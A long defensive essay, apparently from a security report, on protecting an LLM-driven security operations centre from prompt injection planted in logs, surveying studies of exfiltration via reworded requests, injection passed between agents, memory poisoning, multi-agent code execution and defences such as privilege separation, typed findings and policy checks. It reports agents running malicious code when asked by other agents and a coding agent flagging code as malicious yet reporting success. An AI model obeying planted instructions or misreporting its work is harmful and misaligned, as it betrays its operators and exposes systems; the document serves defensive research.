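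Models refuse some of these requests. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, put a dummy secret in an agent's context and let it read web content that asked for the secret. The agent's tools recorded its attempted actions without carrying them out. GPT-4o refused all ten kinds of openly worded request, but it complied every time with the most effective wordings that presented the same leak as a mandatory integrity signature or a routine configuration field.

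Rahman and Kim then removed the instruction to keep the secret confidential, which made little difference. The openly worded requests still failed, and the success rate of the reworded ones rose from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the margin of error. They conclude that the model confuses data with instructions rather than overriding a rule it has understood. If so, adding "never disclose credentials" to an investigator's prompt won't protect it much.

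An attacker can also try to phish the analyst through the investigator's summary, tricking them into giving up a password. According to Tenable's *The Trifecta*, the Cloud Assist flaw could have allowed phishing. The user might not have suspected anything because, according to Tenable's advisory, the planted text stayed hidden in the log details until the user clicked "Additional prompt details". In a SOC, the analyst would be reading a summary from a tool they trust. If they enter an administrator's password on a page that the summary links to, the intruder obtains a defender credential without attacking the policy check.

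A SOC can block most of these leaks with moderate effort. It can send lookups through a small program that accepts only addresses that ordinary code has copied from the telemetry, so the model can't append anything to them. The program can query a reputation database instead of contacting the address, which also avoids alerting the intruder to the investigation. The report viewer can show links as plain text. Confidential data may still end up in the report, which more people can read than the original records, so the SOC also needs to limit what the investigator can query.

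### Wasted work and poisoned notes

An attacker who can trigger alerts can decide when the investigator works and on what. Canale measured a computing cost of $0.0008 to $0.009 for each alert the model judged, so a thousand decoys would cost the company at most $9, though an agent that runs many searches per alert would cost more. Analysts' time is a much tighter limit than computing cost. Canale assumes that a team can tolerate ten false alarms a day, and each decoy the agent passes on to a person uses up one of them. In the LevelBlue demonstration, planted text made a summary name an unrelated payroll workstation, and somebody would have had to examine it while the real intrusion continued.

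Planted text can also outlast the incident if the agent keeps notes. An investigator with no power over hosts or accounts may still write to a case file or a memory used in later investigations. Suppose the message leads it to record, as background, that m.osei travels abroad every month. Some weeks later the intruder signs in from another country, and the agent finds its own note and closes the alert. By then the original log line may have expired, and the note looks like the SOC's own finding.

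*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a worked example, not an experiment, of the same mechanism in a coding agent. The agent chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. An attacker submits false reports that secure libraries failed and that a malicious one worked, and the agent starts recommending the malicious library to other users. One suggested safeguard is to check whether a single source supplies most of the results, for example 90% of the failures recorded for one tool. A SOC could apply this to an agent's notes by storing the records each note is based on and discarding notes based only on fields an outsider can fill in.

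Training raises the same problem. Canale suggests that a SOC whose telemetry has to stay in-house could train a small model on its own labelled alerts. If somebody closed an alert because of a cover story, that alert would go into the training data as an example of harmless activity.

### When reading requires running commands

Log searches are easy to make read-only because the log system has a separate permission for searching. Collecting evidence from the machine itself is harder to make read-only. A computer's memory, including programs that were never written to disk, is lost when it shuts down, so a collection program has to run while the machine is on. Permission to run that program is often permission to run anything.

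Cado Security's *How to Tighten IAM Permissions for SSM in AWS* describes a case of this. The product collects forensic evidence from virtual servers in AWS, Amazon's cloud. For live captures, it sends commands to the servers through an Amazon service called Systems Manager (SSM), which is faster than copying a whole disk and can capture the memory of running programs. By default, the product's credential can run any command on every server connected to SSM. The credential is meant for gathering evidence, but it permits a script that deletes a database as readily as one that copies memory. If an investigation agent could use that credential freely, one of Shah's planted commands would work through it.

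In the restricted version, AWS accepts the credential's commands only for servers that carry a particular tag, a label the customer attaches. The company could limit the agent to the servers under investigation by tagging only those, provided the agent can't add tags itself. The credential still lets the agent run arbitrary scripts on any tagged server.

Copying the disk avoids running anything on the server, but it requires more than read access. Cado Security's *Removing and Tightening IAM Permissions*, an older page, lists permissions the product may need, including those to start and stop its own worker machines, copy disks, and use encryption keys to open protected ones. The list also includes permission to isolate a server, which customers can remove if they don't use that feature. A SOC that connects an agent to such a product without removing that permission has given its investigator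 a containment tool.

Nakajima's laboratory agent ran commands on another machine after reading planted text, which shows the risk of letting a model drive a forensic tool directly. It is safer for a separate collection program to hold the credential and accept only a host name and a type of evidence. The program runs a fixed script and gives the agent a copy of the evidence to analyse. Planted text could still make the agent request a memory capture from the wrong machine, which would use up some storage and put that machine's passwords where the agent can read them.

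## Can injected instructions travel from the findings to the response agent?

Injected instructions can reach the response agent because it reads what the investigation agent writes about the logs. Suppose the company has split its single agent in two, and the investigator finds the failed login with the message in its username field. It might report that security staff have confirmed the activity on FIN-112 as an approved test, and that they recommend shutting off BKP-01 and r.lind. The response agent reads this as a colleague's report, and nothing in it shows that the "confirmation" came from a username.

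Injected instructions can reach the response agent through the investigator's report, which makes this a second-hand injection. The investigator may copy the hostile text word for word, but a paraphrase can be more dangerous. A paragraph of English looks odd in a log's username field, but when the report restates its claim in the investigator's neat wording, the response agent no longer sees that odd location and has less reason to doubt the claim than the investigator had.

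### Carried instructions and false facts

A carried instruction is text in the findings that the response agent obeys, such as "shut off BKP-01". A false fact is a wrong value in the correct field, such as BKP-01 listed as the compromised host. An agent that acts on a false fact is still doing what its operator asked, but with bad information.

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, similarly distinguish prompt injection, where the attacker's text tells the agent what to do, from data injection, where it only supplies information the agent uses for its user's task. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide and runs the commands in it. The attacker didn't have to trick the agent into treating data as instructions, because the user had already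 told it to follow the guide. A SOC makes the same mistake if it tells the response agent to carry out whatever the investigator recommends.

Injected instructions and false details need different defences. Keeping the attacker's wording away from the response agent stops injected instructions from reaching it. A false detail, such as a wrong host name, still gets through unless it is checked against records the attacker can't write to.

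### Attacks that crossed a handoff

AppOmni, a company that sells security tools for business software, demonstrated second-hand injection in Now Assist, the agent product of ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for IT support tickets. The test went as follows:

1. A user who could create tickets, but not read other people's, wrote a ticket description addressed to any agent that read it. It asked the agent to copy in the text of a confidential ticket, and to find other agents if it couldn't do this itself.
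2. An administrator asked an agent that reads and categorises tickets to handle this one.
3. That agent recruited a second agent, which could change records, and the confidential text ended up in the user's own ticket.

The agents worked with the administrator's permissions because the administrator had started the task. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. AppOmni has a product to sell, but ServiceNow confirmed that the agents had behaved as intended and clarified its documentation. Aaron Costello, who found the problem, told The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". By default, agents that a customer publishes to the same channel join one team and can call on each other, so an investigation agent without write access could ask a more powerful agent to make changes for it. AppOmni advises customers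 to put powerful agents in separate teams and to have a person supervise any tool that changes records or sends email.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports attacks on three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. In most of these teams, an orchestrator (a model that hands out the work) has one agent read files or web pages and another run code. The researchers prepared a file whose text imitated an error message claiming that the file could only be viewed by running it. The reading agent reported the error. The orchestrator, still trying to finish the user's task, had the code agent run the file, which would have given the attacker control of the machine.

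When Triedman and colleagues started the attack from a malicious web page, it succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the setup and averaged over the models. Older injection wordings succeeded in at most 1%. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when asked outright, but it did so in 58% to 90% of trials of the web attack. The researchers describe the reading agents as laundering the attacker's request, so that it arrives as the output of a trusted agent. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added a warning beside it, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

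These teams had an agent that would run any code, and the models date from 2024. An attacker could do much less with a response agent that has a short action allowlist. But a SOC might overlook this route, because the attack travelled in an error report. A SOC that restricts the findings but leaves status messages as free text would let through a false notice that the log server can't respond until BKP-01 goes offline.

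Models may also be less careful with requests from other agents. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) found that all 18 models they tested would run malicious software when another agent asked, including models that had refused when the request came another way.

### A reader and an actor

Cheng and Tsao, two researchers at the security company Trend Micro, ran the most direct test of the separated design. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), they split an email assistant into a reader and an actor and measured how much each part of the defence contributed.

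Cheng and Tsao took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send messages that its user hadn't requested. The challenge collected 461,640 submissions, of which 41,173 succeeded in its first phase. Cheng and Tsao removed duplicates from these and ran the remaining 22,899 against a single agent built on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. Only 649 (2.83%) still worked, and they used those for all the later tests.

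The defence has two parts:

- **Two agents.** The reader sees the raw email, and its only tool stores a summary. The actor can fetch that summary and send email, but it never sees the original message.
- **Structured output.** The model has to write its summary in JSON, a text format with named fields. The fields are the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items.

A small validator program also checked each JSON summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It recorded what it found but let every summary through.

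| Task | Attacks | Structured output alone | Two agents alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise 2 emails | 149 | 6 (4.0%) | 1 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Summarise 10 emails | 211 | 30 (14.2%) | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Answer from 10 emails and retrieved documents | 116 | 7 (6.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with an attack that steals budget figures | 173 | 49 (28.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| All | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 |

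Splitting the agent protected against injected instructions far more than structuring its output did. With structured output alone, the same model read the hostile email and held the tool for sending mail, so a persuasive message could still make it send an email.

However, injected content still appeared in 63.7% of the summaries when both parts were in place. The reader couldn't send email because the design gave it no tool for that. The actor did have the tool, and it didn't act on the planted content it received, but that protection depends on how one model behaved. Cheng and Tsao think the summary strips away the persuasive framing that made the original text effective. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and they concede that the defence would weaken if attackers learned to write instructions that survive in the summary's fields. A field for action items seems a likely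 target.

The 0% may not hold in a SOC. The assistant summarised email or answered questions about it, so an instruction to send a message had little to do with its task. A response agent exists to isolate machines and disable accounts, so "isolate BKP-01" would look like ordinary work. The challenge's participants were also targeting a single assistant, and none tried to get a message through a summary to a second agent.

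The validator blocked nothing, so the experiment doesn't show what blocking would add or how many legitimate summaries it would reject. A SOC might find such a filter impractical, because genuine findings often contain email addresses and fragments of commands. Cheng and Tsao also don't report how well the two agents did their ordinary work.

The 100% attack success rate against the single agent is also a weak baseline, since Cheng and Tsao kept only the attacks that had already succeeded against it. Models can respond differently to the same input, so some of the 649 attacks might have failed on a second run, which the paper doesn't report. This probably matters more for the 14.18% than for the two-agent results, which are too close to zero to be explained by variation between runs. Even so, zero successes in 649 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.5% for attacks of this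 kind.

### Attacks written for the handoff

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a team of six agents to analyse financial documents and wrote 50 attack texts for each of 14 routes into it. When a text failed in the early rounds, they rewrote it to get past the warnings in the agents' prompts. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, counting the worst result among three models.

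They then added four defences, one at a time and together. A filter on everything that entered or left an agent cut injection through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%, but left injection between agents at 31%. Limiting each agent to the tools for its role also left injection between agents at 31%. The same would apply in a SOC, because a response agent that isolates the wrong host is using a tool its role allows. A monitor for unusual communication patterns lowered injection between agents to 24%.

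Cryptographic signatures on messages, with a record of where each message came from, lowered it to 2.8%, and all four defences together lowered it to 1.2%. The result for signatures is hard to apply to second-hand injection, because a signature proves which agent sent a message, not that its contents are true. An investigator that has repeated the intruder's false claim would sign that report like any other. Signing does prevent an outsider from forging a report.

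Paul and Nandy didn't revise the attacks again after adding the defences, and they say that an adaptive attacker might do better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) supports this. It reports that recent models are still vulnerable to injections found by a group of agents that share notes as they search, and suggests that more capable models make better attackers. It tests the models' own resistance, so it provides little evidence about how well a reader and an actor would hold up together. The attacks by Nasr and colleagues on twelve published defences also suggest that an adaptive attacker might do better.

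An intruder attacking a SOC doesn't normally see the findings or the response agent's reasoning, so they can't easily tell why an attempt failed. They may be able to practise on their own copy of the product, though, so the SOC shouldn't rely on their ignorance.

### The dual-model pattern

A stricter approach is to keep the attacker's words away from the response agent altogether. Willison (2023) proposed this for personal assistants in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

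Suppose an analyst wants to tell the IT helpdesk what happened on FIN-112:

1. The privileged model asks for the day's records. The controller fetches them, stores them, and returns only a label, VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the records to the quarantined model and stores its answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to send VAR2 to the helpdesk. The controller fills in the text and sends it.

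The privileged model never sees the records or the summary, so instructions in them can't reach it. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. He says to treat everything else the quarantined model writes as "potentially radioactive", even after other models have processed it.

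Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also doesn't stop people from being fooled by what they read. In the example, the helpdesk receives whatever the intruder got into the summary.

The pattern is also awkward for containment. A response agent that knows only that VAR2 exists can't decide whether to isolate a computer or disable an account. If VAR3 holds the name of the host to isolate, the intruder may have influenced that name. The response agent won't obey an instruction hidden in VAR3, but it also can't see that the host is BKP-01.

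Willison later welcomed CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, as an answer to a flaw in his pattern. According to Willison, CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program and checks each step so that data goes only where it should. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the checks matter because an attacker can still supply bad values to a valid plan, and untrusted data can influence which existing branch runs, even though it can't add steps to the program. If a SOC's plan includes a branch that closes harmless incidents, the message in the username field might still send FIN-112 down that branch.

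### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim and colleagues' Prompt Flow Integrity system deals with false facts as well as injected instructions. It uses a trusted agent with a powerful access token and an untrusted agent with a weak one. The trusted agent receives a label in place of each piece of untrusted data, much as in Willison's design. Ordinary code tracks the labels and alerts the user when the trusted agent is about to use labelled data in an operation the untrusted agent isn't allowed to perform, or to read the data as instructions. The alert shows the data, where it came from and how the agent would use it.

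Kim and colleagues tested the system on command-line tasks and on AgentDojo, a set of tasks involving email, banking and similar services. Across four models, an ordinary agent completed 27.84% of the AgentDojo tasks without an attack succeeding, and the protected agent completed 55.67%. For the command-line tasks, the share was 2.63% without protection and 67.79% with it. No attack on the protected agent succeeded, but they counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever the system alerted the user, so this result depends on the user reading the alert and refusing.

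They also ran an earlier system, f-secure LLM, which hides untrusted text behind labels but doesn't track where the data goes. It stopped prompt injection but not data injection, as one would expect if injected instructions and false facts are separate problems.

Protection made the agent slower and less capable at some tasks. The average AgentDojo task took 8.91 seconds instead of 5.45. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that an ordinary agent completed but the protected agent didn't, and found that the model had used the labels incorrectly in more than half of them. The system raised about 1.5 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.1 for a version that asked about every tool call.

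In a SOC, the targets of almost all containment actions come from telemetry, so this system would ask a person about nearly every action. The company could avoid some of these requests by having code copy the possible targets from the incident record, but the choice between those targets would still depend on what the investigator had read.

### Letting only certain data types cross

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, loosen Willison's pattern so that the privileged agent can learn something from untrusted text. The quarantined agent may pass on only numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. Free text stays behind a label, as before. Jacob and colleagues call this type-directed privilege separation. They reason that a command needs free text, so data of these types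 can't carry one.

A long enough list of numbers could in principle encode a message, so the code that checks the fields should also limit the size and quantity of the numbers. With those limits, protection against instructions hidden in the findings doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

Jacob and colleagues tried the method on three agents:

- A shopping agent has to buy a product that matches a request, and a planted review tries to put it off the right one. In the protected version, the quarantined agent turns each review into two numbers, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the medians and the number of reviews.
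- A scheduling agent arranges meetings by email, and the other party tries to extract the user's calendar. The quarantined agent passes on only a list of proposed time slots. The meeting's description stays hidden from the privileged agent, and the software copies it into the calendar entry.
- A bug-fixing agent reads a report and repairs the program, and the report contains an instruction to create an unrelated file. The quarantined agent passes on a number that identifies the faulty file and a list of line numbers.

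| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks succeeding, unprotected | Attacks succeeding, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The first two agents lost none of their successes, but the bug-fixing agent lost more than two thirds. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the missing description, since a file and some line numbers show where the problem is but not what is wrong. The protected runs also seem to have included the planted instruction not to fix the bug, so the attack may have caused part of the drop.

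Containment work in a SOC is probably more like scheduling than bug fixing. Isolating a host requires a host and an action, each picked from a short list, much as a meeting time is. Undoing an intruder's changes to a server is closer to bug fixing, because the agent has to know what happened. With only a few typed fields to read, a response agent doing simple containment has so little to decide that a fixed playbook might replace it.

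Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop misinformation. In their example, an agent trades shares based on social media, and an attacker could mislead it by posting many negative comments about a company. The shopping agent's medians are similarly reliable only if most of the reviews are honest. The attacker in a SOC investigation can often write as many log entries as they like, so counting entries is a poor way to determine what happened.

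### What typed findings cannot stop

Suppose the company adopts typed findings. The investigation agent has to fill in these fields, and code rejects anything that doesn't fit:

- a host, given as its number in the company's inventory;
- an account, given as its number in the directory;
- a verdict for each, chosen from harmless, suspicious and compromised;
- the numbers of the log records that support the verdict.

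The inventory number is safer than the host's name because an intruder who can add a machine to the network may be able to choose its name. Jacob and colleagues also identify files by number.

The message in the username field can no longer reach the response agent, because no field in the findings can hold the claim that security staff approved a test or the request to shut off BKP-01. But the investigator still reads the message, which could mislead it into reporting false findings even if every field has a valid value.

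| What the investigator reports | What the response side does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BKP-01 is compromised | The response agent proposes isolating BKP-01, and the policy check refuses because the incident record doesn't name it | The backup server stays online |
| FIN-112 and m.osei are harmless | Nothing | The intruder keeps copying files |
| m.osei is compromised, FIN-112 is harmless | The response agent disables m.osei, and the policy check approves | The accountant can't sign in, and the intruder still controls FIN-112 |

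The incident scope stops only the first error. The third may be the hardest to notice because the incident record would show a successful containment action against a compromised account, and an analyst skimming it might think the response had worked.

The record numbers help a little. Code can confirm that the records exist and concern the right host, and it can require at least one from a source the intruder can't write to. This would catch a verdict that rests only on the failed login. But an intruder can also create genuine evidence. If they use FIN-112 to send a burst of connections to BKP-01, the network equipment will accurately record traffic between the two machines, and the investigator has to work out which is at fault.

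That ambiguity becomes dangerous if the company lets findings extend the incident scope. Real intrusions spread, so the investigator will sometimes be right that another machine belongs in the incident. But if a typed finding is enough to add BKP-01 to the record, the policy check that refused to isolate it will then approve the same proposal. Someone or something other than the investigator needs to confirm each new host before the response agent can act on it.

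## Can fixed playbooks carry out what a language model proposes?

A fixed playbook can carry out a model's proposal if someone has already written one for that action. No model then needs a response credential. The response agent writes a proposal, ordinary code checks it, and the playbook, which holds the credential, runs the action. A misled response agent can still submit a bad proposal, but it has no other way to change a system.

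SOCs already have most of the parts this needs, and the new one is the policy check between the model and the playbook. Many SOCs run playbook software, and the open standard CACAO lets them write playbooks in a format they can share with other organisations. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (2025) notes that earlier studies found gaps in how organisations design and use playbooks, so existing playbooks may need work.

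### One proposal and its checks

In the FIN-112 example, suppose the investigation agent has correctly reported that the accountant's workstation is compromised. The response agent reads the typed findings and writes this proposal:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Incident | 2041 |
| Action | isolate host |
| Target | host 1187 (FIN-112's number in the inventory) |
| Evidence | log records 88213 and 88240 |

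Record 88213 is the firewall's entry for the copying to an outside address, and record 88240 comes from the endpoint agent on FIN-112. The proposal has no field for reasons. The policy check then goes through it in order:

1. The code checks the form. Each field must hold a number or a choice from a fixed list. The code refuses a proposal with a missing target, an extra field or free text.
2. It looks for the action on the allowlist. Isolating a host is there, but running a script isn't, so the code would refuse that.
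3. It confirms that incident 2041 exists and is open. It refuses proposals for closed incidents, since an old finding shouldn't justify a new action.
4. It checks that the incident record names host 1187. A proposal to isolate BKP-01 fails here.
5. It checks the cited records as it would those in typed findings. The firewall's entry passes because the intruder can't write to it, but the code would refuse a proposal that cited only the failed login.
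6. It checks the order of steps. Isolation can happen at any time, but the code would refuse to restore FIN-112 from a backup before somebody had collected evidence from it.
7. If the company requires a person's approval for the action, the code looks for a record of it. Without one, the proposal waits for an analyst.

The playbook then finds host 1187 in the endpoint console, sends the isolation command, confirms that the machine has lost its connections, writes the result to the incident record and opens a helpdesk ticket for the accountant.

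The approval check is easy to get wrong. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a similar gate for agents that run operating-system commands. Early versions accepted content that had changed after approval and let an agent reuse an approval. In the corrected version, each approval works once and contains a hash, a short value computed from the approved content that changes if the content does. The code recomputes the hash just before the action runs. With these checks, an analyst's approval to isolate FIN-112 in the example would not cover another host, or the same host a week later.

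The SOC should also record why each proposal passed or failed. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a SOC system that keeps a tamper-resistant ledger. For each incident, the ledger records the policy version, the evidence cited, the time and the human sign-off. Risk officers who evaluated the system before deployment repeatedly called the ledger its most critical asset.

### The action-selector and plan-then-execute patterns

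*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents that resist injection. All six require that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. Two of the patterns resemble the proposal design.

In the action-selector pattern, a model translates a person's request into one of a set of predefined actions and never sees the results. An analyst might type "cut the accountant's workstation off", and the model would select the action that isolates host 1187. Text in the logs can't mislead the model, because it doesn't read them. But the analyst has to read the evidence and decide what to do, which is most of the work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also point out that designing the predefined actions takes much of the effort, and that the system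 rejects reasonable requests nobody anticipated.

The proposal design also uses a fixed list of actions, but its response agent reads findings that come from telemetry, so it doesn't share the pattern's immunity to prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a blog post about the paper, takes the strict view that we should assume an attacker who gets any text into a model's input controls everything the model produces. A SOC that accepts this should write its policy check as if the intruder had written the proposal. Willison also doubts that short text fields are safe, since an attacker might fit an instruction into a 30-character name, which is another reason to use inventory numbers.

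In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a full list of steps before it reads any untrusted data, and the data can't add steps afterwards. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can change the body of the email but not its recipient. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) adds that ordinary code can carry out the steps, and that a person or another program can inspect the plan before it starts.

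For the FIN-112 alert, the plan might be to fetch the day's records, ask the investigation agent which host and account are compromised, isolate that host, disable that account and write a report. The message in the username field can't add a step that disables r.lind, but it may influence which host the investigator names. The company also gives up the ability to change the plan partway through. Del Rosario and colleagues warn that a fixed plan becomes a liability when it is wrong and the system can't make a new one. A planner that never receives the results also can't judge whether it has enough evidence to act.

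A planner can allow for this by writing branches, for instance one for a real intrusion and one for an accountant on holiday. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo plans, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen between steps. As with CaMeL, false information could still send an agent down a harmful branch of an approved plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering.

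Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that branch steering succeeded in 89.5% of attacks on agents that planned in advance and 94.4% of attacks on ordinary agents. When the planner set which sites, tools and values the agent could use in each branch, and code enforced those limits, attack success fell to 0% and the agents kept 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. However, an attack counted as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at that point, and closing the FIN-112 incident as harmless wouldn't break any.

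A playbook is also a plan, one that a person wrote long before the incident, so an intruder can steer it in the same way if it branches on log contents. One part of Zingrillo and colleagues' defence suits the policy check. Their code accepts a security-critical value if it comes from the user or an authorised source, and refuses the same value if only untrusted content supports it. When no trusted source can supply the value, the system asks the user. Under this rule, the company's code would accept host 1187 because the incident record names it, whatever the findings contain.

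### SOCpilot

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy check on 200 closed cases from one financial-sector SOC. About three quarters of the cases concerned malware or suspicious activity. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a response plan for each case, choosing from five possible actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a host, reset administrators' credentials, block an outside address and restore a host.

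Barbieri and colleagues wrote four rules of three kinds:

- One rule makes isolation mandatory when the telemetry shows a particular sign that an intruder has a command line on the machine.
- One rule sets an order, with evidence collection before restoration.
- Two rules require approval, one for restoring a host and one for isolating it.

A program called the verifier applies the rules to each plan. It inserts missing steps and removes actions that lack required approval. If a plan only restores a host, for example, the verifier adds evidence collection and deletes the restoration.

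Each model drafted every plan twice, once with the rules in its prompt and once without, for 800 plans in total. Barbieri and colleagues used 1,147 recorded tasks to work out what the SOC's analysts had done in the same cases, then compared the plans with those actions.

| Model | Rules in prompt | Plans that broke a rule | Share of analysts' actions in the plan | Share of plan that matched analysts, before verifier | Same, after verifier |
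|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 36% | 75.7% | 82.7% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 87% | 76.3% | 66.7% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 54% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 47% | 74.0% | 81.1% | 97.3% |

Putting the rules in the prompt made Claude's plans break them far more often, and GPT's slightly less often, a change Barbieri and colleagues call borderline. They don't explain why the models differed. The rules mention restoring a host, which may have prompted Claude to include it, since nearly all of its extra violations were restorations. The models also had no way to mark an action as "subject to approval", so a plan that listed a sensible later step counted as a violation.

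The verifier changed 56% of the plans and removed 466 actions, of which 431 were restorations and 35 were isolations. Recall, the share of the analysts' actions that also appear in the plan, did not fall. Three reruns of the experiment gave similar totals.

The recall result is weaker than it sounds, because the verifier could hardly have lowered it. The analysts' record contains no restorations, so deleting 431 from the models' plans couldn't reduce recall. The verifier also deleted 35 isolations, the same number that the models proposed and the analysts hadn't carried out. Barbieri and colleagues had no approval logs, so they took approvals from the same mapping that turned the analysts' tasks into catalogue actions. The verifier therefore probably kept an isolation where the analysts had isolated the host and deleted it where they hadn't. This would also help explain why the analysts'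 plans broke no rules.

Only the two approval rules fired. None of the 200 cases contained the sign that makes isolation mandatory, and no plan put restoration before evidence collection. Barbieri and colleagues tested the other kinds of repair separately with a larger set of rules. Those tests show that the code works, but not how often models' plans would need those repairs. They added the approval rule for isolation after auditing the same 200 cases. The models drafted plans that were never executed, and no attacker was trying to mislead them.

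SOCpilot shows that the same code can apply the same rules to two models that respond differently to a prompt. Jing's more hostile test supports this. Jing told three models to require approval before any dangerous operation, and together they allowed 78.1% of dangerous operations. One allowed all of them because it treated "please execute this" as approval, while the other two asked for confirmation even for legitimate deletions. When Jing repeated cases with identical settings, each model gave the same answer in every run in only about 50% to 70% of cases.

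### What code can and cannot verify

Code can verify a proposal's form, the order of its steps, whether an approval exists and whether the target is in scope. Each check compares the proposal with a record that the company controls. The checks give the same result every time, and planted text can't change how they work.

Code can't verify that the evidence is true. It can confirm that record 88213 came from the firewall, but not that the copying was theft rather than a scheduled backup. It can sometimes show that a claim is impossible. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's theory of an attack against the network layout and each account's privileges. If FIN-112 has no route to a server, the attacker can't have reached the server from there, but the existence of a route doesn't show that anyone used it.

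Code also doesn't detect what a proposal leaves out unless someone has written a rule for it. In 515 of SOCpilot's 800 plans, the models left out a reset of administrators' credentials that the analysts had carried out. No rule covered resets, so the verifier passed those plans. It also passed 90 proposals to block outside addresses, a step the analysts hadn't taken.

A SOC could use a second model for the questions that code can't answer. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes sending clear-cut requests to fixed rules and requests that depend on context or purpose to a "semantic engine". A second model may catch honest mistakes, but it would read the same telemetry as the investigator, so a cover story that fooled the investigator could fool it too. Barbieri and colleagues considered using a model as the judge but rejected the idea because the model's verdicts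 could change from run to run.

Sending doubtful cases to a person is safer if the system identifies them reliably. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a runtime that sends irreversible, high-impact and low-confidence actions to human review. Code can use a list to identify irreversible actions. Confidence is less reliable if the model supplies the score, because planted text that changes the model's verdict may also raise that score.

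The checking code can also have faults. Jing's gate, together with a sandbox that limits what commands can reach, reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the sandbox accounted for most of the final drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. The system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Jing found four defects in the code, all by running attacks against it rather than by reviewing the design. These figures come from one independent researcher's preprint, and Jing's gate had to judge free-form commands as well as typed requests. A policy check that accepts only a few typed actions should have fewer ways to fail, but a SOC should still test it with hostile proposals before relying on it.

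### Unforeseen incidents

The main argument for giving a response agent more freedom is that playbooks cover only what their writers foresaw. *AgentSOC* argues that static playbooks take little account of context. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what influences incident response, describes a conflict between standard procedures, which make a team predictable, and analysts' creativity. An intruder can also learn common procedures and avoid the behaviour that triggers them.

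Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, offer the most careful version of a model that plans the response itself. Their system asks a model for several possible next actions and has it predict how long recovery would take after each one. It then scores how well the predictions agree:

λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

N is the number of candidate actions, Tᵢ is the predicted remaining recovery time after action i, T̄ is the average prediction, and β sets how strongly disagreement lowers the score. A score of 1 means all the predictions agree. If the score is at or below a chosen threshold, the system holds off, tries the best candidate in a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network) or asks an expert, and gives the model the result. If the score is above the threshold, the system picks the action with the shortest predicted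 recovery time. On four public datasets, recovery was up to 30% faster than with leading models used on their own, such as OpenAI's o3.

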